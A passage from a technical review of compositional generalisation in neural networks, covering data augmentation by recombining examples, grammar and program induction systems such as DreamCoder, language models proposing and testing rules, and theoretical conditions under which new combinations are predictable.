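The part in brackets is a weight matrix specific to this pair of positions. The heads' proportions determine how a few fixed matrices are mixed, so new proportions give a new operation made of familiar ones. Schug and colleagues found that these proportions indicated which subtask the network was carrying out, even on combinations that were new to it. When they made the generated operation more powerful by adding a nonlinear step, the network generalised better on abstract reasoning puzzles.

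*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (Pokel and Grewe, 2026) makes such mixing the basis of its design. Each layer has a library of simple matrices, each the product of two vectors. For every input, the layer searches for a few matrices that together account for the signals from the layers below and above it, and adds them up to form its weights for that input only. The paper's benchmarks cover signals, positions in an image, moving bodies and handwritten digits, but not language.

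New network designs for images are rarely evaluated on the same tests. Testing combinations of attributes thoroughly, such as shape and colour, takes computation that grows explosively with the number of attributes. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) devised a framework that keeps this computation constant and used it to train more than 5,000 image models. They also proposed Attribute Invariant Networks, which improved accuracy by 23.43 per cent over the baselines. Networks that keep the attributes completely separate need 600 per cent more weights than the baseline, while Attribute Invariant Networks need only 16 per cent more. Most of the extra weights used for built-in separation therefore seem avoidable, at least for images whose attributes the designer can list.

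*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) applies a hypernetwork to one-dimensional versions of the ARC puzzles. The hypernetwork receives a few examples of a transformation and writes the weights of a small network specialised to carry it out. The experiment tested transformations withheld from training and new combinations of familiar ones, such as mirroring a row and then filling it in when training had covered each operation separately. Adding a task label improved results on familiar tasks but made new ones harder to handle, much as fixed word meanings encourage memorisation. Although it could write a new network for each task, the hypernetwork was not good at combining operations it already knew. Surprisingly, fully correct answers emerged more clearly for the unfamiliar transformations than for these combinations.

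## Making new training examples by recombining old ones

Researchers can add training examples made by recombining old ones, an approach called data augmentation, instead of redesigning the network. The program that makes these examples isn't given the grammar, so it has to infer which pieces can replace each other, and a mistake adds a false example to the training set.

### Swapping fragments that share their surroundings

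Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, relied on an old idea in linguistics, that pieces of language found in the same surroundings probably belong to the same category. The method joins each input and its output into one string. A fragment is anything cut out of that string, and it can have several parts, such as the word "walk" and the action WALK. The rest of the string, with gaps where the fragment was, is a template. The program then does the following:

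1. It finds two fragments that occur in the same surroundings, meaning the same words within a set distance of each gap. On SCAN the whole template has to match.
2. It finds another template in which the first fragment occurs.
3. It puts the second fragment into that template and adds the result to the training data.

Take four commands:

- "walk" → WALK
- "jump" → JUMP
- "walk twice" → WALK WALK
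- "run and look" → RUN LOOK

"Walk" with WALK and "jump" with JUMP both fit the template "__ → __". "Walk" also fits the template of the third command, "__ twice → __ __". Putting "jump" in that template gives the correct example "jump twice" → JUMP JUMP.

But "run and look" with RUN LOOK also fills the template "__ → __", as any complete command does. Substituting it for "walk" in the third command gives "run and look twice" → RUN LOOK RUN LOOK. The correct output is RUN LOOK LOOK, because "twice" in SCAN applies only to the verb phrase just before it. Andreas limited fragments on SCAN to four symbols, which excludes long ones like this, but admitted that the rule is "obviously wrong" as a general principle of language. The rule can still help if its errors do less harm than the shortage of data it makes up for.

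On SCAN, recombining examples did much more good than harm. Adding 395 new examples to the 12,620 in the add-jump split raised a recurrent network's accuracy from 0 to 87 per cent. On the around-right split, where the useful swap replaces "left" with "right" throughout a command, accuracy rose from 0 to 82 per cent. The new examples included only 5 per cent of the test commands for add jump and 1 per cent for around right, so the network had to generalise to get most of them right. The add-jump result depends on three training examples, the complete commands "walk", "run" and "look". Without them, the program would have no evidence that "jump" behaves like other verbs.

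Real questions gave smaller gains. On a version of GeoQuery with SQL outputs, accuracy on new query patterns rose from 39 to 49 per cent. Andreas checked 100 of the new examples by hand and found 96 grammatical and 98 with a query that matched the question. One faulty example was a question about "the population of the area of the largest state". On SCHOLAR, another set of questions with SQL queries, accuracy on new patterns stayed at 3 per cent because the queries seldom reuse parts that could be recombined. The rule was least reliable on Wikipedia text, where only 51 of 100 new sentences made sense.

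### Finding exchangeable words automatically

*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2022) restricted the swaps to single words and made them safer. An alignment program first pairs words with the output symbols they regularly occur with, such as "baked" with *bake*. A second step gives words the same type if they share a context anywhere in the training data. During training, the method swaps two words of the same type, together with their meanings. For example, "A cake was stabbed by Scarlett" becomes "A cake was baked by Scarlett", and the verb in the logical formula changes to match.

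Akyürek and Andreas proved that such an exchange always turns one correct example into another, as long as correctness depends only on the types of the symbols and on which symbols share a meaning. Each symbol has to replace the other. Suppose a picture shows one yellow and one green object, and the answer to "How many yellow objects?" is 1. If green replaces yellow in the picture and the question, the question becomes "How many green objects?" and the picture shows two, so the answer 1 is wrong. Swapping the two colours keeps the answer correct, because the picture still has one object of each colour.

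They tested this on questions about computer-generated scenes. In training, cubes came in four colours and cylinders in four others, and the test swapped the two sets. A transformer's accuracy rose from 73.3 to 85.9 per cent with two-way exchanges and to 84.4 per cent with one-way replacement. On a standard test without the swap, it fell from 93.6 to 92.0 per cent. On COGS, a recurrent network's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent, well short of the 98 to 99 per cent that systems built for such tasks had reached. The method needs only the alignment and the sorting of words beforehand when it is used on text, but images also require a separate network that turns each picture into a grid of symbols. Training that network took ten hours on four graphics processors.

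Unlike Gordon and colleagues' equivariant network, this method needs no hand-made list of interchangeable words, and any network can train on the result.

### Fixed meanings and shuffled meanings

MLC also changes the data and leaves the transformer alone. The difference lies in what happens to the meanings. Let $(x, y)$ be a command and its output, and let $g$ exchange some words and also exchange the matching actions. Augmentation adds the example

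$$(g \cdot x,\; g \cdot y)$$

MLC's shuffle on SCAN rearranges the words by $g$ and the actions by an unrelated $h$, and does the same to every study example in the episode:

$$(g \cdot x,\; h \cdot y)$$

Augmentation turns "walk twice" → WALK WALK into "jump twice" → JUMP JUMP, while the shuffle might turn it into "jump twice" → LOOK LOOK. The augmented example is correct throughout SCAN, so the network can store the meaning of "jump" in its weights, whereas the shuffled example is correct only within its episode.

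After training, an augmented network therefore answers without study examples but needs more training to learn a new verb. An MLC network can take a known word's new meaning from a single study example, with its weights frozen, but it needs such examples every time. If augmentation swaps words that aren't interchangeable, it adds a false example of the language to the training set. MLC's shuffles can't contradict the study examples, because they only rename things and do so consistently throughout an episode.

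These augmentation programs use context to find roughly the word classes that Lake and Baroni gave MLC by hand. Like MLC's shuffles, swapping single words puts "jump" or "hedgehog" into positions where they didn't appear in the training data, but never gives a sentence a new length or structure.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* tests transformers on COGS sentences in which a phrase like "the cake on the plate" is a subject for the first time. Adding 60 per cent more training sentences, made by swapping words in old ones, left accuracy at about 2 per cent. Adding other kinds of noun phrase, such as ones with adjectives or relative clauses, raised it in steps to 92.4 per cent, although the tested structure never appeared in training.

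### Sampling from an inferred grammar

To make longer sentences, a program needs rules whose results can go into other rules. In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) inferred a grammar of such rules from the training examples. Their method builds on the one Shaw and colleagues used in their hybrid of a grammar and T5. On SCAN, the final grammar had 20 rules.

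Qiu and colleagues used their grammar to write training examples, whereas Shaw and colleagues had used theirs to answer questions. Each rule gets a probability that depends on the rule it plugs into. The program starts with a blank and fills it, for instance with "x and y". It then fills x with "z twice", z with "jump" and y with "walk", which gives "jump twice and walk" → JUMP JUMP WALK. Qiu and colleagues sampled 100,000 examples for each dataset and trained T5 on an equal mix of original and sampled examples. They also tested Andreas's fragment substitution with T5. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent.

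| Test | T5 alone | With fragment substitution | With grammar sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add jump | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| SCAN, length | 14.4 | 10.5 | 99.2 |
| SCAN, maximum compound divergence | 15.4 | 22.8 | 99.4 |
| COGS, generalisation set | 89.8 | too slow to run | 99.5 |
| GeoQuery, length | 41.8 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
| GeoQuery, new compounds | 69.2 | 66.5 | 74.9 |
| Calendar requests, new mixtures | 34.7 | too slow to run | 51.6 |

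The last row comes from requests to a digital assistant, such as "create an event with my manager". These need both calendar functions and a company's organisation chart, and the training set had only eight examples that combined the two.

The hybrid of grammar and T5 could improve on T5 only where the grammar had an answer. The grammar covered only 6.6 per cent of the calendar requests, and the hybrid's overall accuracy on them was only 36.5 per cent. Training T5 on sampled examples also helped with questions the grammar didn't cover. In GeoQuery's length split, the grammar covered only 29.0 per cent of the test questions, but T5's accuracy on the rest rose from 35.4 to 61.3 per cent. T5 evidently learned something from the new examples that carried over to sentences the grammar can't produce.

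The method still needs a grammar that fits the data reasonably well. Qiu and colleagues could not infer a useful one for CFQ, where "edited and directed" and "directed and edited" must give the same query, because their rules cannot ignore the order of phrases. Inference took up to ten hours on the calendar data, even when spread over many machines, and training T5 took up to six hours on 32 of Google's specialised processor cores. Accuracy also depended on the number of samples. It was 63.8 per cent on SCAN's maximum-divergence splits with 1,000 samples instead of 100,000.

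### What deeper sentences require

For COGS, Qiu and colleagues also sampled more deeply nested sentences, which they knew the test would contain. Yao and Koller (2024), in *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization*, showed how much the choice of what to sample matters. They sampled new outputs from a grammar of the outputs alone, then translated each one back into a sentence using a second network trained on the original examples in reverse.

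A grammar with probabilities fitted to the training set rarely produces deeply nested examples. Suppose the rule that nests one more phrase applies one time in ten in training. Eight nestings in a row then have a probability of $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. If nesting and stopping are instead equally likely, the probability is $0.5^8$, or one in 256.

On the COGS sentences with nested phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table"), T5 alone got 24.1 per cent right. It reached 51.2 per cent with examples from the fitted grammar and 87.8 per cent with examples from a grammar that gave equal weight to every option. On nested clauses, equal weights raised accuracy only from 32.3 to 50.7 per cent. With a grammar fitted to the test set, which nobody would have in practice, accuracy on nested clauses was 95.1 per cent.

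*Type Diversity* argues that many augmentation methods succeed by recovering the test examples, so that the network no longer has to generalise. This objection is weaker for Yao and Koller's evenly weighted COGS sample, which contained none of the test sentences and only 0.2 per cent of the test formulas. But their SCAN sample contained every output sequence in the length test, so the rise there from 4.4 to 60.5 per cent is poor evidence of productivity. The method also needs someone to supply the output grammar. That is easy for a database language, which has one by design, but not for a natural language such as French.

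In *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) lengthened sentences without a full grammar by swapping whole phrases. Two phrases count as interchangeable if their first words belong to the same class and their last words do too. The method can therefore replace "largest" with "largest city in the smallest", which turns a question about the largest state into one about "the largest city in the smallest state". Repeated swaps make sentences longer still. A second version learns to favour the swaps that are hardest for the network. The improvement over the best earlier methods was up to 66.5 per cent on SCAN, 10.3 per cent on COGS and 1.4 per cent on GeoQuery, the only one of the three datasets written by people.

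### Examples written by language models

Language models can now write the new examples. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, labelled real instructions with the skills they call for, such as mathematical calculation or code debugging, and grouped skills that often occur together. A program then picked unusual but sensible combinations, and a language model wrote instructions and answers for them. Training an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on 4,000 of these examples raised its score on WildBench, a benchmark of complex instructions, from 34.2 to 36.3. Two similar models gained less than half a point. Models without earlier instruction tuning gained far more, but training on random pairs of skills gave them most of the same benefit. None of the benchmarks is built around combinations of skills left out of training,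 so the gains could reflect better answers in general rather than a better ability to combine skills.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, ran a more controlled test, with Lake among the researchers. A model answers the parts of a problem, a fixed rule joins the answers, and the model trains on the result as if it were the correct answer to the whole. This can fail in three ways, which the researchers isolated with small transformers:

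- The answers to the parts may be wrong. A model that started with 99.4 per cent accuracy on one-room mazes reached 80.9 per cent on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9 per cent reached 19.4.
- The joining rule may be wrong. If 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, gluing the blocks together gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105 instead of 3405, because the rule ignores the carry.
- The rule may never produce certain answers. One task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. When the program joins two strings and keeps the longer of their runs, it misses any run that crosses the join. Filtering out those cases removed the errors but left the model without examples of such runs, and its accuracy on the longer ones was close to zero.

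They then tried the method on Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, with Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. The model first learned 119 single commands. It then wrote the command for each step of a longer task, and a program joined these commands into a chain. After training on chains of two to four commands, the model also did well on chains of five and six. By contrast, a model trained on its own direct answers to the longer tasks made little progress.

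Thirty of the commands never appeared in the training chains, much as "jump" appears only alone in SCAN's training data. On chains of two to six commands, accuracy was 88 per cent when every command had occurred in training chains, 73 per cent when one had not, and 46 per cent when none had. Pre-training and practice on single commands kept the model from the complete failure of the early networks on "jump", but they did not make up for the lack of training examples that combined each command with others.

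## Inferring an explicit grammar or program

The grammar in Shaw and colleagues' hybrid came from a full training set for a single language. Other systems infer a grammar from a handful of examples. A neural network proposes rules in a written notation, an ordinary program checks them against the examples, and an interpreter applies the rules that pass to the query. Frequent wrong proposals do little harm because the checks are quick and exact.

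### A network that writes grammars

Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, built such a system for the coloured-circle language. Its network reads the study examples, as MLC's does, but writes out an interpretation grammar instead of the answer to a query. During training, a program samples a grammar $G$ from a meta-grammar and generates study examples $S$ from it. Gradient descent then looks for the weights that maximise

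$$\sum_{\text{episodes}} \log p_\theta(G \mid S)$$

Training therefore needs the true grammar of every episode, which MLC's network never receives. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the network proposes about 35 grammars a second for up to 30 seconds. A program runs each one on the study examples and stops at the first grammar that reproduces them all. If time runs out, the system uses the grammar that reproduced the most examples.

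Suppose there are four study examples:

1. dax → RED
2. wif → GREEN
3. dax blicket dax → RED RED RED
4. wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN

The network might start by proposing this grammar, whose last rule joins neighbouring words:

- ⟦dax⟧ → RED
- ⟦wif⟧ → GREEN
- ⟦u₁ blicket u₂⟧ → ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₂⟧
- ⟦u₁ x₁⟧ → ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦x₁⟧

One proposed grammar reproduces the first three examples but gives GREEN GREEN RED for the fourth, "wif blicket dax", so the program rejects it. Another has ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₂⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ in its third rule and reproduces all four examples. The interpreter then applies this grammar to the query "dax blicket wif" and outputs RED GREEN RED.

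Four examples don't fully determine the grammar, because a version in which "blicket" can take strings of any length would pass the same check. The two versions agree on "dax blicket wif" but not on "dax wif blicket dax". The answer to the second is RED GREEN RED GREEN if "blicket" takes only single primitives, and RED GREEN RED RED GREEN if it can take longer strings. The search returns whichever version it finds first. Nye and colleagues saw errors of this kind when there were few study examples, but with 50 or more the system got less than 1 per cent of queries wrong.

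On the 14 study examples that people had learned from, the system answered 98.75 per cent of the queries correctly, compared with 80.7 per cent for people. Without the search, using only the grammar built from the network's most likely symbol at each step, it got 37.5 per cent. Lake's memory network got 25 per cent. The search also helped with larger grammars. The training grammars had two to four function words, but the system still got 96.0 per cent of queries right with seven and 77.5 per cent with thirteen. Its accuracy did not fall as outputs grew longer, whereas MLC failed on every one of SCAN's longer commands. The interpreter applies a rule as often as the string requires, so a correct grammar works for outputs of any length.

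SCAN's training sets are too big for the network to process at once, so the program draws 100 commands, spends 20 seconds searching for a grammar that fits them, and draws another 100 if it finds none. The table gives accuracy in per cent for this procedure and three weaker ones.

| SCAN split | Search, new examples after each failure | Search, one set of 100 examples | No search | Memory network, same training |
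|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 100 | 13.3 | 0.88 |
| Length | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Add jump | 100 | 43.3 | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| Around right | 100 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 0.03 |

One trained network handled all four splits, and finding a grammar took between 34 and 75 seconds on average. Lake's memory network, which had nearly solved add jump when only the verbs changed meaning, failed here because the whole grammar changed in every episode, including the meaning of words like "twice".

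The perfect scores depended on some preparation. To make sure their meta-grammar could generate SCAN's grammar, Nye and colleagues added words with an empty output (as "turn" has) and a second rule for joining words. They also chose the 100 commands to resemble the training episodes in length and to include "opposite" and "around" more often. Even with the right family of grammars, a program that tried about 1,000 of them a second without a network to guide it found nothing useful in three minutes.

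They also tested the method on number words from real languages. The system received a language's basic number words and 30 longer examples, and had to work out the value of new expressions up to 99,999,999. Its meta-grammar drew on English, Spanish and Chinese. It got everything right in English, Chinese, Japanese, Italian and Korean, and scored 94.5 per cent in Greek, 80.0 in Spanish, 75.5 in French and 69.5 in Vietnamese. Number words are among the most regular parts of a language, so this is a mild test, but the system scored above 75 per cent in five of the six languages not used in the meta-grammar.

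### Adding new functions to the language

Nye and colleagues fixed the form of the rules by hand. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, let the system extend its own programming language. DreamCoder starts with a few basic functions and a set of tasks, each of which consists of a few inputs and outputs. It then repeats three phases:

1. While "awake", it searches for a program that solves each task. A neural network looks at the examples and estimates which functions the solution is likely to use.
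2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms and looks for pieces they share. A shared piece becomes a new function if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. In the "dreaming" phase, it makes up tasks by combining library functions at random, solves them, and trains the network on these solutions and the earlier ones.

For example, one task might be to double every number in a list and another to subtract one from every number. Both solutions contain the same loop through the list, but this becomes clear only after rewriting them. DreamCoder turns the loop into a function that applies any operation to every item, which programmers call "map". Like "twice", "map" then works with operations it has never appeared with.

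New functions can build on old ones. In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. A typical sorting program has five function calls in the learned language and 32 in the original one. Ellis and colleagues note that search difficulty is roughly $b^d$, where $b$ is the number of plausible functions at each step and $d$ is the length of the program. With 20 plausible functions, five calls allow about 3 million programs and 32 calls allow about $4 \times 10^{41}$. A bigger library makes programs shorter but adds choices at each step, most of which the network rules out.

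On 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent within ten minutes before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards. With an hour per problem, the limit in a 2017 competition, it solved 84.3 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for the best competitor. The competition provided a separate hand-made set of functions for each problem, while DreamCoder used one library for all of them. Learning usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. When Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder little more than the basic functions of a 1959 programming language, it needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises.

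### Learning the basic operations too

Someone still has to choose DreamCoder's starting functions. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, removed this requirement in simple settings. Their system, the Neural Theorizer (NEO), learns from pairs of observations taken before and after a change, with no description of the change. Its symbols have no meaning at first. One network compares the current state with the "after" observation and picks a symbol, and a second network changes the state according to that symbol. These steps repeat until the two match. The second network is the same for every pair, so a symbol is useful only if it stands for an operation that many changes share.

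In the grid-world test, an object moves up, down, left or right on a 10 by 10 board. NEO trained on sequences of one to three moves, which in the hardest setting covered a third of the possible combinations. Some moves never occurred alone in training. NEO then had to infer a program from one pair of boards and apply it to a different starting board. It was right 93.3 per cent of the time on new combinations and 84.5 per cent on longer sequences of up to eight moves. Three comparison systems scored zero on both.

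Those systems describe a whole change with a single vector. One of them transferred familiar combinations to new boards 98.3 per cent of the time but could not break a combination into its parts. Another could often reproduce a new pair, but it failed on every other board, so its vector evidently described the particular "after" board rather than the moves. The comparison is good evidence that a system needs to split changes into steps, but weak evidence of how NEO ranks among compositional methods, because none of the systems it was compared with could build a program.

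NEO did worse at arithmetic, where it had to explain how one number became another through multiplication by 2, 3, 5 or 7. In the setting with the fewest training combinations, it got 34.5 per cent right on new combinations and 3.8 per cent on longer ones. When it sampled 1,024 programs and chose among them, these scores rose to 75.9 and 52.4 per cent, so it had learned useful operations but often picked the wrong sequence. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports a similar dependence on search. Its system, which also invents its own operations, got 91 per cent on new compositions when gradient descent adjusted the program at test time, but only 23 per cent with a simpler search.

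NEO is less exact than Nye and colleagues' interpreter because a trained network carries out each operation. Training is also sensitive to the weight placed on short programs. When Baek and colleagues set this weight too high, NEO stored whole combinations as single symbols, and accuracy on new combinations fell from 97.6 to 16.0 per cent. They describe NEO as a proof of concept for small sets of operations and short programs, and expect noise to cause problems.

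### Language models that propose and test rules

A large language model can propose rules without training on sampled grammars because it has already learned from so much text and code. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested this with GPT-4 on the coloured-circle task. When GPT-4 answered queries directly, it got 61.7 per cent of them right but never got every query in a task right. In a second method, GPT-4 wrote grammar rules, a parser applied them to the study examples, and GPT-4 could revise the rules up to twice after seeing the mistakes. This method got every query right in 95 per cent of the tasks.

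GPT-4 was much worse at applying its rules than at finding them. When it had to apply the rules itself, the share of tasks it solved fell from over 80 per cent to almost zero. Small changes to the examples could also make it fail. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones apply rules far better, but the experiment shows that the interpreter matters because it follows a rule exactly, whoever proposed it.

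A rule that fits the examples can still be wrong. Asking GPT-4 for five grammars per round instead of one reduced its success from 95 to 85 per cent, perhaps because one of five was more likely to fit the study examples by accident. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) likewise found that repeated revision improved the fit to the given examples but sometimes left a substantial gap in performance on new ones.

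Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, examined where such a system goes wrong, using 100 tasks in which a hidden rule changes lists of numbers. A language model wrote 64 hypotheses in English, condensed them to eight, and turned these into Python programs that it could test and repair. The system learned roughly as many rules as people did from the same number of examples, and more than models that wrote a program directly. But it could need 257 calls to the language model for one task.

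The main obstacle was generating a correct hypothesis. At least one of the 64 hypotheses was correct in only 46.4 per cent of trials, and condensing them lost the correct hypothesis in about a quarter of those trials. When a correct hypothesis survived, the final program was right 95.9 per cent of the time. When there was no correct hypothesis either before or after condensing, the program was still right in 37.0 per cent of cases, so some of the success came from writing and testing code rather than from the stated hypothesis.

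When several rules fit the examples, a system can request another example instead of guessing. The method in Chan and Cotterell's *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) samples many programs from a language model and looks for the input whose output would best distinguish between them. In the "blicket" grammar, "dax wif blicket dax" is such an input because its output would show which version is right. On a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model that chose its own queries, and it usually needed fewer examples.

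The best accuracy was still only 41.5 per cent. Chan and Cotterell used open models with between 3 and 32 billion weights, well short of the strongest systems of 2026. Every model was also overconfident. The programs a model gave the highest probability were right much less often than its probabilities implied, so the search could stop early at a wrong answer.

With a strong model, the same loop of writing and checking can work in a much more open setting. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that come without instructions. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and the system checks the predictions by replaying the whole history of the game. The model can then plan inside the program without using up moves. As soon as a prediction fails, the plan stops and the model revises its rules. Scores compare the number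 of moves with that of first-time human players, with the human baseline set at 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 with this system and 58.7 with its ordinary coding tools.

Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9. It scored 58.8 when the model kept its rules in prose instead of a program, and 62.3 when it no longer checked them against the history. In one game played without the checks, a revision improved predictions on the current level, but the share of past moves that the program explained fell from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent. The program and the checks both raised the score, even though the model already reasoned very well in prose.

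### Rules need reliable symbols

Grammars and programs work on symbols, and in most of these tests the symbols are given. If the input is an image, the system must first recognise what it contains, a step called symbol grounding. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, used pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku to test whether a network that recognises the parts correctly can also combine them.

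One model learned to go from the picture to the finished puzzle in a single step. The other used logical rules to refine its solution over many steps, and was corrected after each step during training. Both recognised about 95 per cent of the training digits. The multi-step model solved 31 of 50 puzzles with digits new to it, against 4 for the single-step model. It also solved 52 per cent of puzzles with new arithmetic rules, against 22 per cent, and 36 per cent of hard puzzles that needed longer chains of reasoning, against 4 per cent. Overall, the multi-step model scored 51.2 per cent and the single-step model 11.3 per cent.

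Shahid and Rothe conclude that recognising symbols is necessary but not sufficient for compositional generalisation, which needs its own training objective. Their results support the conclusion that recognition was not enough. The evidence that a separate objective is needed is weaker, because the better model also had a different design, and the experiment did not include a model that worked in steps but learned only from finished puzzles.

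A system with correct rules can also learn the wrong symbols. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way. The error goes unnoticed until someone reuses the labels in an ambulance, which may run red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

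### What explicit rules cost

When the search finds the right grammar, the system handles every combination of the grammar's words at any length. A grammar with a general rule for "twice" and an entry for "jump" cannot fail on "jump twice", so it comes close to the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, though only by using the kind of symbolic system they defended. People can also read the learned grammar. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (2021) reports that a system learned seven rules for the coloured-circle language, which a reader can compare with the true grammar one by one.

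These benefits require a notation that can express the right rules. SCAN's grammar fits in about fifteen lines, but no one has a comparable grammar for English, and the hybrid parsers and stack machines ran into the same limit. A general programming language can express almost anything, but it makes the search much harder. *Narcissus* (2026) notes that checking a program takes little compute, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program size. Learned libraries and language models have made it possible to find much larger programs, but the search is still limited by program size.

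Strict checks also assume that the examples contain no mistakes. If someone had written GREEN GREEN RED as the output of "wif blicket dax" in the four-example grammar, the program would have rejected the right rule and accepted the wrong one. Nye and colleagues' system could fall back on the grammar that fits the most examples, but that helps only if no wrong grammar fits them all. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) notes that *Patterns Over Principles* (2025) found that noisy examples also easily disrupt the rules language models infer. DreamCoder can instead learn rules with probabilities. From a column of numbers such as −4.26 and −1.69 with a single −1 among them, it inferred a pattern that usually produces decimals and occasionally a whole number.

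People are less strict than these programs about fitting every example. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers that more than 1,700 people had given to ARC's grid puzzles. A language model edited the correct program for each puzzle to reproduce people's wrong answers, and succeeded for about half of them. In 20.9 per cent of the successful cases, the program fitted some of the examples but not all of them. The programs were also shorter than the correct ones, by more than the editing method alone could explain. Ignoring an example is a mistake when all the examples are correct, but the same tolerance might help a learner whose examples contain errors.

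## Conditions under which new combinations are predictable

A learner that fits every example can still be wrong about a new combination, because several rules may fit the examples and disagree about the new case. The two versions of the "blicket" rule did this, and it can happen in plain arithmetic too. Suppose that the value of a pair is the sum of a part that depends on $a$ and a part that depends on $b$:

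$$f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$$

A learner knows that $f(a,b)=g(a)+h(b)$, and that $f(1,1)=3$, $f(1,2)=5$ and $f(2,1)=7$. Changing $b$ from 1 to 2 adds 2 when $a$ is 1, so it must also add 2 when $a$ is 2, which gives $f(2,2)=7+2=9$. The learner doesn't need to find $g$ and $h$, and couldn't, because adding 1 to every value of $g$ and subtracting 1 from every value of $h$ leaves every sum unchanged.

Now let the two parts interact:

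$$f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b) + c\,(a-1)(b-1)$$

The last term is zero for all three known pairs, so the data fit any value of $c$, and $f(2,2)$ is $9 + c$. If the parts are multiplied instead of added, the answer is $7 \times 5 / 3$, or about 11.7. The answer 9 depends on an assumption about how the parts combine, which cannot be inferred from these three pairs, however often they are repeated.

Even when the output is known to be a sum, $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, predicting every new combination requires training pairs that connect all the values of $a$ and $b$. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 1 to 4, and suppose training covers every pair made of 1s and 2s and every pair made of 3s and 4s, but none that mixes the two groups. Adding 10 to $g(3)$ and $g(4)$ and subtracting 10 from $h(3)$ and $h(4)$ changes no training value, yet it lowers $f(1,3)$ by 10. None of the eight mixed pairs is predictable, although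 every number has appeared in both positions. Adding any one of them to the training set makes the other seven predictable.

A network may also fail when the data determine the answer. MLC's network failed on chains of "kiki" and "gazzer", although the study examples allowed only one answer.

### When the way of combining is known

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a general version of the additive argument. Their example is a picture with two simple shapes, called sprites, each with its own position, shape, size and colour. A program draws each sprite separately, and a composition function $C$ lays one drawing over the other:

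$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\, \varphi_2(z_2)\big)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the properties of the two sprites, and $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ draw them. The additive rule is the case in which $C$ is a sum. A model that reproduces the training pictures perfectly will also get every new combination right if it meets three main conditions:

- It uses the same $C$ as the process that made the pictures.
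- Training includes every value of each sprite's properties that occurs in the test.
- Training shows each sprite in enough different company to reveal all of it.

The third condition matters because the front sprite can hide the back one. If the two always sit in nearly the same place, some pixels of the back sprite never show, however much of this data there is. The proof also needs technical assumptions, such as smooth functions and training points that fill a region.

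Wiedemer and colleagues then trained networks to draw the pictures from the sprites' properties. One kind drew the whole picture at once, while the other drew each sprite separately and combined the drawings with a built-in $C$. The scores are $R^2$ values, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average picture.

| Training pictures | Network | $R^2$ on all combinations |
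|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Whole picture at once | 0.931 |
| One sprite varies, the other stays almost fixed | Whole picture at once | −0.500 |
| One sprite varies, the other stays almost fixed | Separate drawings, built-in $C$ | 0.951 |
| The same, with some positions missing | Separate drawings, built-in $C$ | 0.895 |
| Sprites always close together | Separate drawings, built-in $C$ | 0.589 |

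When some positions were missing from the training set, the errors occurred exactly at those positions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. No training set could meet the third condition for a network whose $C$ allowed transparent pixels, yet that network still scored 0.979.

How widely the theorem applies depends on the first condition. A designer can often supply $C$ for layered images or for instruments playing together, but Wiedemer and colleagues name language as a case where nobody knows $C$ in advance and the model would have to learn it. Their networks also received the true properties of each sprite, which a camera image does not provide. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives similar conditions for the reasoning that language models write out, where the modules behind the text are hidden.

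### Slow, sudden and absent generalisation

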